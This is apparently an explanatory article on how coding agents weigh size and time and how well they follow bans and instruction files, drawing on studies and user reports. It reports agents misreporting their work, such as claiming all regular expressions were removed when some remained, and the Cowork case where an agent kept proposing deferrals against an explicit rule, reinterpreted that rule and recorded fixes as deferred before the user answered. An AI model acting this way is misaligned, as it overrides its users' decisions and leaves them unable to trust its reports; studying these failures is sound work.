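Inflated time estimates would arguably make an agent defer larger jobs, where it could save people the most time. Suppose an agent does any job that it expects to finish within two hours and defers the rest. It will do a five-minute job even if it overestimates the time tenfold, because 50 minutes is still under the limit. But it will defer a one-hour job if it overestimates the time threefold, because three hours is over the limit.

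The measurements support this only in part. Agents overestimate their own time most on short tasks, but the gap between their estimates for a human and for themselves widens as tasks get longer. An agent that quotes human time would therefore misjudge long tasks the most.

The argument also assumes that agents defer work because of how long they expect it to take. Testing that would require a record of the jobs agents turn down and their time estimates for those jobs.

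### Agents that change too much

Much of the research describes the opposite fault, which is changing more code than necessary. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 automatic repair systems with developers' patches for the same problems. The median system changed about 2.2 times as much as the developers did. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) used two models to judge why successful patches were longer than the human ones. They attributed the extra length to wordy code in about 60% of cases and to work beyond the request in 50% to 65%. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) found that agents' fixes frequently include unnecessary or unsafe restructuring.

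A longer patch isn't necessarily worse. Goel and colleagues undid each block of a patch separately and reran the tests to see whether the block was needed. On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% for developers. Under a stricter check that also compared the program's behavior, agents had a slightly larger share of unneeded blocks than developers. Most of the agents' code was necessary by either measure. But 89% of the unneeded blocks changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on certain inputs, so a reviewer can't safely ignore them.

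Telling a model to keep its changes small helps in some settings. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, excess editing of short functions fell by about a third, and slightly more of the repairs worked. But Luo and colleagues found that such instructions hardly reduced patch size on whole projects. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, leading models passed more than 76% of the tests, but fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary, even when they were explicitly told to debug minimally.

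Agents also edit code that needs no change. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 200 bug reports about problems that developers had already fixed in the code. The right response was to leave the program alone, apart from tests and documentation. The models changed it anyway in 35% to 65% of cases, sometimes after recognizing that the bug was gone. The researchers tried raising the effort level on one model, and it made no significant difference.

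Telling the models to reproduce the bug first, and to make no changes if it was gone, worked much better. Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone 80.5% of the time, up from 65%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so 88.5% of the time, up from 60.5%. Asking the models only to reproduce the bug did not help, so the improvement seems to have depended on telling them they could leave the code unchanged.

Gloaguen and colleagues then tried 150 cases in which the code contained a faulty or incomplete fix, so this time the models should have changed it. Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 70.7% of them, and in 81.3% when it had permission to do nothing. This is a danger for the date-parsing program, because once option A is in place, an agent that receives the next complaint may see the patch and conclude that someone has already fixed the bug.

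### Newer models build more features themselves

Ong and Vikati's study gives a different picture of how much work an agent takes on. They gave Claude Code short requests such as "add user authentication" in four new projects, without naming any product, and recorded whether it used an existing tool or wrote the feature itself. In February 2026, it wrote its own code in 252 of 2,073 identifiable choices, or 12%. In June, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the test with two newer models. The table also shows caching, which means storing results so a program doesn't have to fetch or compute them again.

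| Model | Custom code, all categories | Custom code, caching |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Fable 5 | 21.4% | 57% |

Amplifying, which sells such tests to software vendors, attributes the increase to the newer generation of models. However, it had tested the three older models in February, and Anthropic was changing Claude Code's system prompt in the months between, which may account for some of the difference. The classification is also rough, since only about 80% of the 50 "custom" answers that Ong and Vikati checked by hand were features that Claude Code had built from scratch.

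Some of these choices resemble option A, although a model that writes its own login system isn't avoiding code. Asked to add caching to a small Python program, Fable 5 wrote a simple cache in the program's own memory and noted that the user could replace it with Redis, a widely used separate caching program, once several copies of the program were running. It named Redis as the replacement for all 16 of its custom caches, and it named a product to switch to later for 53 of its 163 custom builds across all categories.

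That may be good judgement. A program that runs as a single copy has little need for Redis, and in another case Fable 5 pointed out that the outside service required an account only the user could create. But if the user already knows that the program will have to grow, the model could be putting off necessary work. Neither study recorded how much work the model expected each option to take, so they can't show whether code size or implementation time influenced the choices.

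### How one assistant can do both

An assistant can reject one option as too much work and then over-build another, because it makes the two decisions at different times. When it compares options, it sums up each in a few words, and a line count or time estimate is easy to include. When it writes the code, it adds one check or helper function at a time, usually without estimating how much work each adds. In the date-parsing case, it could reject the module for its 600 lines and then add empty-date handling, a fallback format and new documentation to the patch.

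The wording of a request may have the same effect. A bug report implies that something needs changing, and the models that Gloaguen and colleagues tested tended to change something. A question about options doesn't imply any particular amount of work, so the model's priors or a system prompt that asks for minimal code have more influence on the answer.

Both faults may also come from an agent's preference for staying near the original problem. Extra checks, rewritten functions and symptom fixes can all go into code that the agent is already editing, while the shared module requires changes to eleven files in which nobody has reported a problem. An agent with this preference would write long patches in one place and still avoid a repair that requires changes across the program. This explanation fits unrequested restructuring less well, at least where the restructuring spreads to other files.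 Testing it properly would require following the same agent from its recommendation to its finished patch, which none of these studies did.

### When size and time are fair criteria

A user who hasn't ruled out size and time should want an assistant to consider them, provided that it counts the right things, such as the work of reviewing the change. Weber and colleagues cite a company where a productivity mandate doubled both code output and the load on reviewers. But line count is only a rough guide to that load. Luo and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers reject large patches mainly for being more likely to contain unnecessary changes, not for their length itself. If the module replaces the same block of code in twelve files, a reviewer may review it faster than 100 lines of unrelated edits.

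The number of files matters more for the risk of breaking something. One of the twelve might import orders from an American supplier, for whom 03/04 means the fourth of March. That file works today, and the shared module would break it. A good assistant would check for such cases and name any it found, which is much more useful than calling option A "low-risk".

A deadline can also justify choosing A. If the user has a demonstration in an hour, there isn't time for an extra hour and a half of review, so A is the right choice for today. But the deadline has to be the user's own, because agents in subaud's experiments gave very different time estimates for the same work depending on how urgent the prompt made it sound.

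Size matters in the long run because people have to maintain the code, so the relevant figure is how much code remains after the change. Suppose each of the twelve date parsers is 40 lines long. Option B deletes those 480 lines and adds 120 for the module and the calls to it, so it changes 600 lines but leaves the program 360 lines shorter. Option A changes 20 lines and leaves all twelve parsers in place. An assistant that concludes B means more code to maintain because it changes more lines is wrong.

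In *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, Willison (2026) defends line counts as a measure of productivity. Before agents, a developer who produced 200 lines of working, tested code in a day had done extremely well, and 50 or 60 was more usual. An agent that raises this to 1,000 lines of the same quality makes a real difference. The new limit is how much code a person can keep track of, so the size of a program still matters even when writing it takes almost no effort.

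Willison also worries about conceptual integrity, a term from Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month* for how well the parts of a program fit together without surprises. Slow coding used to protect it, because a developer would drop an idea for an odd feature if it meant a week's work. If the feature takes an hour, it's much easier to justify, and the program collects features that don't fit together.

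If Willison is right, an assistant's inflated estimates could do some good by discouraging features that nobody needs. But they discourage cleaning up code just as much. The shared module gives the program one way of reading dates instead of twelve and adds no feature, yet an assistant that estimates that it will take several days may advise against it.

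## How well do explicit prohibitions hold?

No published experiment appears to have tested an instruction to ignore line counts or implementation time. Researchers have found that coding agents follow written rules in general about three times in four, and less often when a rule goes against what the model would do without it. But agents can also break working code by following an outdated instruction.

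### Reports of bans that failed

Many people forbid time estimates, but few report the results. A second rule file, titled *No Time Estimates*, contains the line "Never produce wall-clock time estimates" and requires agents to describe effort by scope, number of agents and number of passes instead. The existence of such a file isn't evidence that the ban works.

The nearest thing to a direct report concerns Anthropic's own ban on time estimates, which appears in recordings of Claude Code's system prompt from December 2025 into spring 2026. Yet in April subaud wrote that Claude's "laughably bad time estimates" had become background noise. When asked to plan a sprint that subaud knew would take a few days, Claude estimated weeks. But a request for a sprint plan is more or less a request for a schedule, so Claude may have put the user's request ahead of the ban.

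Users more often report that an agent ignored an instruction about what kind of fix to choose. In the forum thread *Claude quota issue and Gemini sometimes are terrible*, a user complains that Google's Gemini consistently violated a "Root Cause First" principle in the project's instruction file. In *Your CLAUDE.md Instructions Are Being Ignored*, Nahas describes Claude ignoring "always fix root causes" and "no half solutions" partway through a session. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* describes agents that were asked to think about the root cause of a bug. When they found it, they often replied that fixing it would be a lot of work and that they would rather make the simplest fix. These agents openly applied the effort heuristic, but they had not been forbidden to weigh effort.

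More concrete orders fail too. The same author told an agent to remove every regular expression (a pattern for matching text) from a program, but it left some in place and reported that they were all gone. In *AGENTS.MD doesnt seem to work reliably if at all*, a user cut the instruction file to about 99 lines, including "Never support backwards compatibility", but the agent still added code to support old versions. In *Claude models WITH CURSOR constantly (& wastefully) generate .md docs files*, another user banned unrequested documentation, and the agent kept producing it.

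Two replies on Cursor's forum, apparently from its staff, suggest why models ignored users' rules. In *Cursor ignoring .cursorrules*, the staff had checked that the rules reached the model and pointed to their wording, which allowed explanatory comments only "for tools and agents", a phrase that a model working as an agent could misread. In *Cursor ignores rules and policies*, the chat had grown to about 263 messages, and the reply said that any model follows rules noticeably worse at that length.

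Like the other user complaints, these reports establish that bans sometimes fail, but not how often.

### Six weeks of proposed deferrals

The fullest account of a ban failing concerns deferral, which, like the effort heuristic, avoids work now. It comes from the July 2026 O'Reilly article in which a developer asked an AI why it kept pushing to ship. The developer was working on the Quality Playbook, an open-source tool for finding bugs, and used Anthropic's Claude Cowork to plan the work, send instructions to a separate worker agent and review the results. The project had no deadline, and the developer had told Cowork that every outstanding fix would go into the current release.

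Cowork proposed shipping what was ready and moving the rest to a next version that nobody had planned. The developer said no. Cowork made the same proposal a few minutes later, and then a third time.

The pressure to defer kept coming back for about six weeks. When the developer had Cowork search the chat history, it found more than a dozen cases, five of them with the no-deferral rule in the conversation. In one case, a check before the release of version 1.5.6 had found four new items. Cowork labelled one group "Acceptable to defer to v1.5.7", and in the same message quoted the developer's rule against deferrals as a reason to fix three items now. Cowork still had the rule, and the rule had some effect, but Cowork treated it as one consideration among several, when the developer had meant to rule deferral out.

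Cowork changed its wording more easily than its behavior. It had begun calling postponed work "carry-forward", and when the developer asked what that meant, it admitted to inventing a "phantom future release". Within a day it had deferred 11 of 15 findings from a code review. The next morning it proposed shipping with seven known bugs. It argued that the no-deferral rule was against deferring things silently, so documenting the bugs for later was what the rule required. Another time, it offered to fix two problems immediately, then recorded both as deferred before the developer could answer.

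The worker agent, which ran in Claude Code with a fresh context, did much the same. It once listed three options, including deferral, and noted that only the other two followed the rule. This makes it unlikely that a single overloaded conversation caused the problem. However, the worker took its instructions from Cowork, so the two agents were not entirely independent.

The article doesn't give the total number of decisions in which Cowork could have proposed a deferral, so the dozen or so proposals in six weeks might be a large or small share of those decisions.

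### What the audit found

The developer asked Cowork to audit its own messages and label each claim as either visible in the transcript or a guess about causes. The developer also asked Cowork to challenge a theory that models pay most attention to the beginning and end of a long conversation, so being close to finishing may have biased the answers toward wrapping up.

Cowork found no evidence for this. It reported that its answers followed the cue in the previous message, so it acted after a yes and gave a diagnosis after a no. It also remarked that it kept trying to wrap up even during the audit.

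Next, the developer attached the transcript as a file in a new chat. The response described deferral as part of a wider pattern of ending every response with a next action for the user to approve. The developer found similar pushiness in chats about other work and named it "continuation pressure". Anyone with the transcripts can check how the responses end, but the idea that a pressure causes those endings is much less certain, because it comes from models' interpretations of transcripts, written for a user who already suspected something similar.

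### From a banned phrase to a description of "done"

The developer tried three rules in turn. One required a safety pause in scripts that perform destructive operations. It addressed the incident that had prompted it but did not change the wider pattern.

The next rule banned ending a response with "want me to" do something. Cowork predicted in its self-examinations that it would evade the ban by switching to "your call" or "the next step is". The developer replaced the rule within a day, so it was barely tested. The "carry-forward" episode is better evidence against phrase bans, because Cowork stopped using a phrase but continued the behavior.

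The rule that lasted describes how a response should end. After finishing a piece of work, the agent should treat "done" as the normal state. It should not propose next actions, announce work for a future version or leave work waiting for the user's go-ahead. It should ask if it needs a decision, and act if that is the next step. The developer used this rule for hundreds of turns of planning, code review and writing, and the old endings did not return.

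The developer is cautious about this result because a parallel investigation had already found the pressure reappearing in places the rule didn't cover. Wendi Soto, a cybersecurity researcher at King's College London, had independently adopted almost the same rule, but neither Soto nor the developer could tell how much of the improvement came from the rule and how much from their own skill at working around the habit.

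The successful rule also contains three prohibitions and covers far more than the phrase ban did, so its success may come from that broader coverage rather than from its description of "done". The evidence is mainly one developer's experience, with no comparison runs. It also concerns a habit that is related to judging options by size or time but isn't the same.

### Rules that go against a model's habits

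An agent that obeys a rule might have done the same thing without it. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested for this by having nine models do tasks with the rule left out. They classed a rule as against-prior if at least five of the models acted contrary to it. They labelled some of the other rules by judgement instead.

They then gave 12 models 60 coding jobs, three times each. Every job came with 25 to 35 rules, spread across places such as the system prompt, the instruction file and the user's messages. The table shows the share of rules that six of the models followed, including the best and the worst.

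| Model | All rules | Against-prior rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% |

All 12 models complied less often with against-prior rules than with all rules combined, by 5.8 points on average. Against-prior rules make up half of the combined set, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is about twice as large, with compliance of 72% and roughly 84% respectively. If a model does habitually judge options by size or time, a ban on doing so is one of the against-prior rules, which models follow less often.

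Rules that forbid something or set a maximum failed slightly less often (20.8% of the time) than rules that demand an action or set a minimum (23.8%). Of the six families of rules scored, models followed quantitative limits most often (82.6%) and rules about output least often (70.9%). A ban on printing time estimates would probably count as a rule about output.

The exact rates depend heavily on which model judges them. GPT-5.2 helped decide nearly 87% of the verdicts, and when Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two agreed on only 62% of the 116 verdicts that could be compared. The gap itself looks more reliable, because it appears for every model even among the verdicts that a script could reach without a judge, where it averages 13 points.

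Huang and colleagues also ran a smaller test of how an instruction's placement affects whether models follow it, using nine mostly older models and four pairs of contradictory style rules. They put the two rules in each pair in different places and recorded which one the model followed. The system prompt, the instruction file and the user's message tied for first, ahead of the descriptions of tools and of skills, which are reusable packages of instructions. In the date-parsing example, a ban in CLAUDE.md therefore wouldn't reliably override, or be overridden by, a sentence like "Try the simplest approach first" in the system prompt.

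### Compliance over a longer session

The date-parsing user's ban has to hold for a whole session while new requests keep arriving. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models on 100 software projects. A simulated project lasts about seven turns, and in each turn the user asks for new features or changes. About 13 rules apply at any one time, covering content, language, quantity, style, files and workflow.

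| Share of rules followed | Turns 1–2 | Turns 5–6 | Turns 9–10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 77.9% | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 67.7% | 58.2% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 62.5% | 49.7% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 57.7% | 50.5% | 60.6% |

Every model got worse as the session went on, although the stronger ones declined much less. The length of the conversation may not be the only cause, because later turns usually also had more rules to follow. The user could introduce or change up to two rules per turn, and old rules stayed in force.

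Most models followed every rule in fewer than 10% of turns, and even GLM-5.2 did so in only 12.7%. A model can score this low while following each rule most of the time. If it follows each of 13 rules 80% of the time, independently, it will follow all of them in about 5.5% of turns (0.8^13). Still, someone with a dozen standing rules should expect the agent to break at least one in almost every turn.

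Models rarely failed on simple properties such as a file's location or character encoding. They did poorly on quantity rules, such as requiring every code file to contain exactly four comment lines or between 200 and 500 lines in total. This seems to contradict the high rate for quantitative limits in the study by Huang and colleagues. The results probably differ because an exact count is harder to hit than a limit, particularly when the files keep changing. Wen and colleagues do not report prohibitions separately from other rules.

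Rules in the instruction file weakened less over time than rules from the conversation. For 30 of the projects, the researchers also moved the file's rules into the system prompt or the first message, but models usually followed them best in the file. Changing an earlier rule worked less well than adding a new one, which is a problem for a user who starts by asking for quick fixes and later tells the agent to stop caring about speed.

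### Agents that obey an outdated file

These results suggest that written rules have a moderate influence. In October, Xu and Wu (2026) found a much stronger one in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. In one project, the file specified Python's print command for status messages, while every module used Python's logging system. Other projects specified logging where the code used print, so a model's own preference could not explain the overall result.

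Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each had to add a feature to every project. In 720 choices between conventions, they followed the outdated file 90.1% of the time and the code 4.2% of the time. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

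Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever code and documentation disagree and to report each inconsistency. When they repeated the runs, the share of choices that followed the code rose by 87.2 points, to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting existing code, and all the tests passed.

The text around an instruction file seems to matter less than what the file asks for. The version of Claude Code that Xu and Wu tested attached a note telling the model that the file's contents "may or may not be relevant", but it also introduced the file with an order to follow it exactly as written. Codex, which adds no such order, followed the outdated file even more often than Claude Code did. Nahas blames the note for ignored rules, a popular complaint that these results make less convincing.

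A written instruction can also make a change much smaller. The Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format, tested an instruction file containing a single request to keep changes scoped. On an ambiguous task, the median change over five runs was 26% smaller because the agent left out defensive code that nobody had asked for. In an earlier test with one run per condition, the file had seemed harmful on the harder task, where the agent was 44% slower and produced identical output. A user who judges a new rule by one trial could easily be wrong.

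### Why a coding convention is easier to follow than a ban on weighing size

The agents in Xu and Wu's experiment noticed a conflict and still obeyed the written rule. Cowork noticed a conflict between its plan and the developer's rule but kept deferral on the list. Noticing a rule evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it, and the type of rule probably matters.

| Instruction | What reveals a violation | What the agent should do instead |
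|---|---|---|
| "Use logging, not print" | a print command in the new code | use logging |
| "No time estimates" | a duration in the answer | leave it out |
| "No deferrals" | work assigned to a later release | do the work now |
| "Do not weigh size or time" | a recommendation that changes when only the figures change | not specified |

A coding convention, such as one for logging, applies at particular lines of code. The agent knows what to write there, and writing it takes no more work than the alternative. Such a convention is about as specific as an instruction can be, and Anthropic recommends specific instructions.

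The sentence that Xu and Wu added is closer to what the date-parsing user wants, because it is about which of two sources the agent should trust more. So an instruction about how to weigh things can work extremely well. But that sentence specifies which source takes priority, and the agent can apply it by copying the convention in the existing code.

The instruction "Do not weigh size or time" rules out two criteria but doesn't provide any to use instead. The assistant still has to choose between the patch and the shared module using the remaining considerations, and some of these, such as risk, favour the patch partly because it is small.

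Cowork's developer could see each violation, because a proposal to move work into version 1.5.7 appears in the text. Even though the developer could object each time, finding a rule that seemed to hold took more than a month. A user who forbids an assistant from considering size when it compares options can't see violations this way. Nearly all the rules behind the measured compliance rates also concern things an agent visibly writes or does, so those rates may overstate compliance with a ban on a way of weighing options.

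## Why can a banned criterion keep influencing the answer?

A ban on weighing size can fail because it mentions size, because the assistant puts another aim first, because another instruction asks for small changes, or because the ban has less effect among many other rules or in a long session. The ban can also remove line counts from the answer while the assistant still prefers the smaller option. Researchers have studied most of these possibilities, but with forbidden words, formatting rules and attributes such as race, not line counts or hours. How much each possibility explains in the date-parsing case is partly a matter of judgement.

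### Naming the forbidden thing

People who are told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. The instruction "no line counts" might affect a language model similarly, because it puts the phrase "line counts" into the text from which the model predicts its answer.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" Rana asked each question twice, once plainly and once with an instruction not to use the expected word. Rana released the study in January and later reran all of it to correct errors, and the figures here are the corrected ones.

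The pull toward a word is the probability that the model would answer with it if nothing forbade it. Call this P₀, and call the probability with the ban in place P₁, so that the ban's suppression is P₀ − P₁. The stronger the pull, the more often the ban failed. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when P₀ was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. Over all 40,000 samples the relation was roughly

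probability of violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

Individual questions scattered widely around this curve. When P₀ was 0.8 or more, the model's most likely answer broke the ban for about half the questions. The ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average where the answer complied, but by only 0.19 where it didn't. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because the banned word must still have had a high probability to be the most likely answer.

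In failures with a weak pull, by contrast, the ban *raised* the word's probability by 0.41 on average, as we would expect if naming the word had prompted it. But the ban failed on only 62 of the 1,004 questions with a weak pull. Across all questions, the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures it lowered the probability, but not enough, and in the remaining third it made little difference.

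Rana also found that the forbidden word becomes probable only in the last six of the model's 28 layers, which process the text in turn and are numbered 0 to 27. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the result. In layer 27, when the pull toward the forbidden word was strong and the ban was in place, the two parts had opposite effects on the word's score.

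| Contribution to the forbidden word's score in layer 27 | Model obeyed | Model disobeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward part | +9.7 | +12.4 |
| Attention part | −1.2 | −0.8 |

These scores are logarithmic, so each extra point multiplies the word's odds against any other word by about 2.7. In that layer, most of the difference between obeying and disobeying came from the feed-forward part. Without the ban, the contributions were nearly identical for the two groups of questions.

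To check that the late layers cause the outcome, Rana copied the model's internal state at one layer from the run without the ban into the run with it. Before layer 18, this made almost no difference. In the last layers, where the model had obeyed the ban, the copied state undid the suppression and raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38. Where the model had disobeyed, the copied state lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so in those cases the ban had, on average, changed the last layers in a way that made the word more likely.

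The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures and 93% of the successes, so this attention pattern does not explain the failures.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a more general rebound in nine open models. They followed "do not mention X" with up to 1,024 tokens of other text and found that X was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest texts, especially if the text in between was on a related topic. However, any word is more likely soon after it has been mentioned, forbidden or not, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the mention. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models, showed little or no rebound. Mann and colleagues also locate the conflict elsewhere in the network, with suppression in the early layers and amplification by a few attention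 components in the middle ones, so the location may depend on the model or the method.

### From forbidden words to forbidden criteria

Both studies concern single words, which limits what they can explain here. "No line counts" forbids a phrase, and Rana's results suggest that it will fail most often where the assistant would almost certainly have given a line count. "Do not weigh size" forbids a way of using information, so an assistant that has read that option B changes twelve files can let this affect its recommendation even when it is unlikely to mention size.

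The closest experiments on forbidden criteria are about race and gender. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also ran each case with race and gender removed to get the model's blind answer. The table gives the average distance from that blind answer, on a logarithmic scale like Rana's.

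| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

The instructions partly reduced the models' systematic favouring of some groups. But they moved individual answers further from the ones the models gave blind, and both models became more likely to say yes when told to ignore race and gender. A model can't delete a fact it has read, so it has to work out what it would have answered without it, and these two models were bad at that. An assistant told to ignore size could also overcorrect and recommend the shared module because it is the larger option.

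In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), an instruction not to discriminate more than doubled Gemma's measured bias in hiring decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that such instructions brought bias close to zero in simple tests, but that it returned once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. A user who tests a ban on a toy question could likewise wrongly conclude that it works. However, developers train models specifically to avoid discrimination and probably not to ignore line counts, so the size of these effects may be different for coding assistants.

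### A rule the agent ranks below other aims

An agent can take in a rule and still put something else first, as Cowork did when it quoted the no-deferral rule in a message that proposed deferrals. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common this is among coding agents.

The study used 358 tasks from real software projects, each with about eight engineering rules, such as limits on which files the agent may change or a requirement to reproduce a bug before fixing it. Seven models worked on the tasks in two harnesses, OpenCode and Cline. They failed 20,726 times to follow a rule or to combine rules as required, and a language model assigned each failure to one cause.

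| Assigned cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Not noticed (no sign that the agent tried to follow the rule) | 38.2% |
| Ranked lower (the agent understood the rule but put another aim first) | 21.9% |
| Partly followed | 14.5% |
| Misunderstood | 13.3% |
| Interference from the harness | 6.9% |
| Lack of ability | 5.2% |

"Ranked lower" was the leading cause for rules about the scope of a change. Of the rules in the set, these are the most similar to a ban on weighing size, because they also concern how much to change.

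The category covers cases where the agent breaks a rule for one of three reasons: to get working code, to save effort or keep things simple, or to satisfy a different rule. If the second reason is common, the effort heuristic could itself be what overrides a ban on using it, but Zhu, Lei and colleagues don't give that reason's share separately. They do report that when two rules conflicted and the instructions said which came first, agents upheld the more important one 64% of the time. When they failed, they tended to choose the most direct working fix.

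The labels are weak evidence about causes. The labelling model was given the rule and a judge's explanation of the failure, but not the agent's internal workings, and it had to pick one cause even in unclear cases. "Not noticed" means only that the agent left no sign of trying to follow the rule. The absence of such signs would be a poor test of whether an agent missed a ban on weighing size, since an agent that obeys the ban may leave none either.

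Agents followed prohibitions and boundaries comparatively well, such as those on dependencies or dangerous commands. Zhu, Lei and colleagues suggest that a conservative agent often satisfies these rules anyway. Conservatism doesn't help the date-parsing user, because the conservative choice there is the 20-line patch.

### Instructions that pull in opposite directions

The same request may contain "Do not weigh size" from the user's instruction file and "keep it minimal" from the system prompt. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because an assistant could choose the shared module and then write it in as few lines as possible. But it could also apply "minimal" to the choice between the options. It would then choose A because of an instruction that doesn't mention lines or hours.

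Such conflicts seem rare, judging by the failure labels in *ANCHOR*. *ANCHOR* attributes only 6.9% of failures to harness interference, a category that also includes lost context and tool limits. But a system prompt can influence which rules an agent notices or prioritizes, and those failures would appear under other labels. The same model's compliance also depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.4 Mini passed 58.5% of the checks in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, while Qwen-3.5-Flash passed 34.3% in OpenCode and 48.4% in Cline. The harnesses differ in their tools and workflow as well as their prompts, so these gaps don't show the effect of the prompts alone.

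A conflict with the system prompt doesn't explain failures well in models whose prompt no longer asks for minimal changes, which may include Anthropic's newest. But the user's own instruction file can create the same conflict. Many teams ask for small pull requests to help reviewers, and an assistant may treat that as a reason to prefer small solutions.

### Many rules and long sessions

A ban on judging options by size is usually one instruction among many. In the 2025 IFScale test, reviewed in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave models fewer rules for a short essay, mostly about words to include or avoid, and counted the answers that followed every rule.

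| Answers with no violation | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The rate for any single rule is much higher than these figures. If Sonnet 5 follows each of 40 rules independently and equally often, a 23.8% chance of following them all implies that it follows each about 96.5% of the time (0.965^40 ≈ 0.24). The same calculation for ten rules gives 99.4%. On this assumption, adding 30 rules lowers the rate for each one by about three percentage points, and Sonnet 5 would still usually follow a ban in a 40-rule file if the ban were as easy to follow as Eliav's rules.

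Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, used harder rules, such as avoiding a common letter throughout an essay. Averaged over 15 models, the chance of following a given rule when there were k rules was

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added rule thus cut the chance to about 92% of its previous value, and eight rules brought it down to 41%. This factor differed greatly between models: it was 0.977 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.721 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Failures were nearly independent of each other, so particular pairs of rules seldom interfered. Compliance fell most for rules that a model had to keep track of while writing. A ban on weighing size would presumably be one of these if the assistant compares the options at length.

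Long conversations have a similar effect. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models, nearly all open. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by 26% on average with a single rule, by 38% with three rules given at the start, and by 63% when the user added the rules one at a time. Many instruction files also grow one rule at a time, as users add a line after each annoyance, although the harness reloads the file as a whole. Replacing a rule with a new one returned accuracy to its starting level, but it then fell faster than before.

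Some evidence suggests that as a conversation gets longer, models become more likely to break prohibitions than other rules. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules early in a debugging session and asked for a long report between turn 5 and turn 25. Mistral Large 3 obeyed "never use bullet points" in 73% of the reports at turn 5 but in only 20% at turn 25, while it included a required incident number every time. The title overstates the result, though, because the same model obeyed its bans on the first person and on the word "however" at least 97% of the time at turn 25, and Gemma 4 31B obeyed all of its bans. The ban that decayed most was against something models are strongly inclined to use in a long report, which fits Rana's finding about pull.

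Gamage also considers the possibility that a model copies its own earlier answers, so that each report with an incident number or bullet points becomes an example to follow. An assistant that wrote "600 lines, several days" earlier in a session may repeat the pattern for the same reason.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested how well three models followed instructions within a single answer when they also had to solve an extra problem. The models most often forgot instructions about how to end the answer, in some cases half the time, while their compliance with bans on commas or particular words hardly changed. The comparison is rough because there were only six prompts for each type of rule, but the results make it hard to defend a general law that models forget prohibitions first.

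An assistant that follows a rule less as a session goes on may still be able to recall it. The five models Eliav tested answered questions about facts in documents of up to 64,000 tokens almost perfectly. In a session of that length, an assistant could probably quote the ban if asked, but applying it unprompted while writing about something else is a different task.

Overload also can't explain why an assistant prefers small options in the first place. When an overloaded assistant stops following a rule, it does what it would have done without the rule. If it then recommends the patch, it already had that preference.

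### New words for the same ranking

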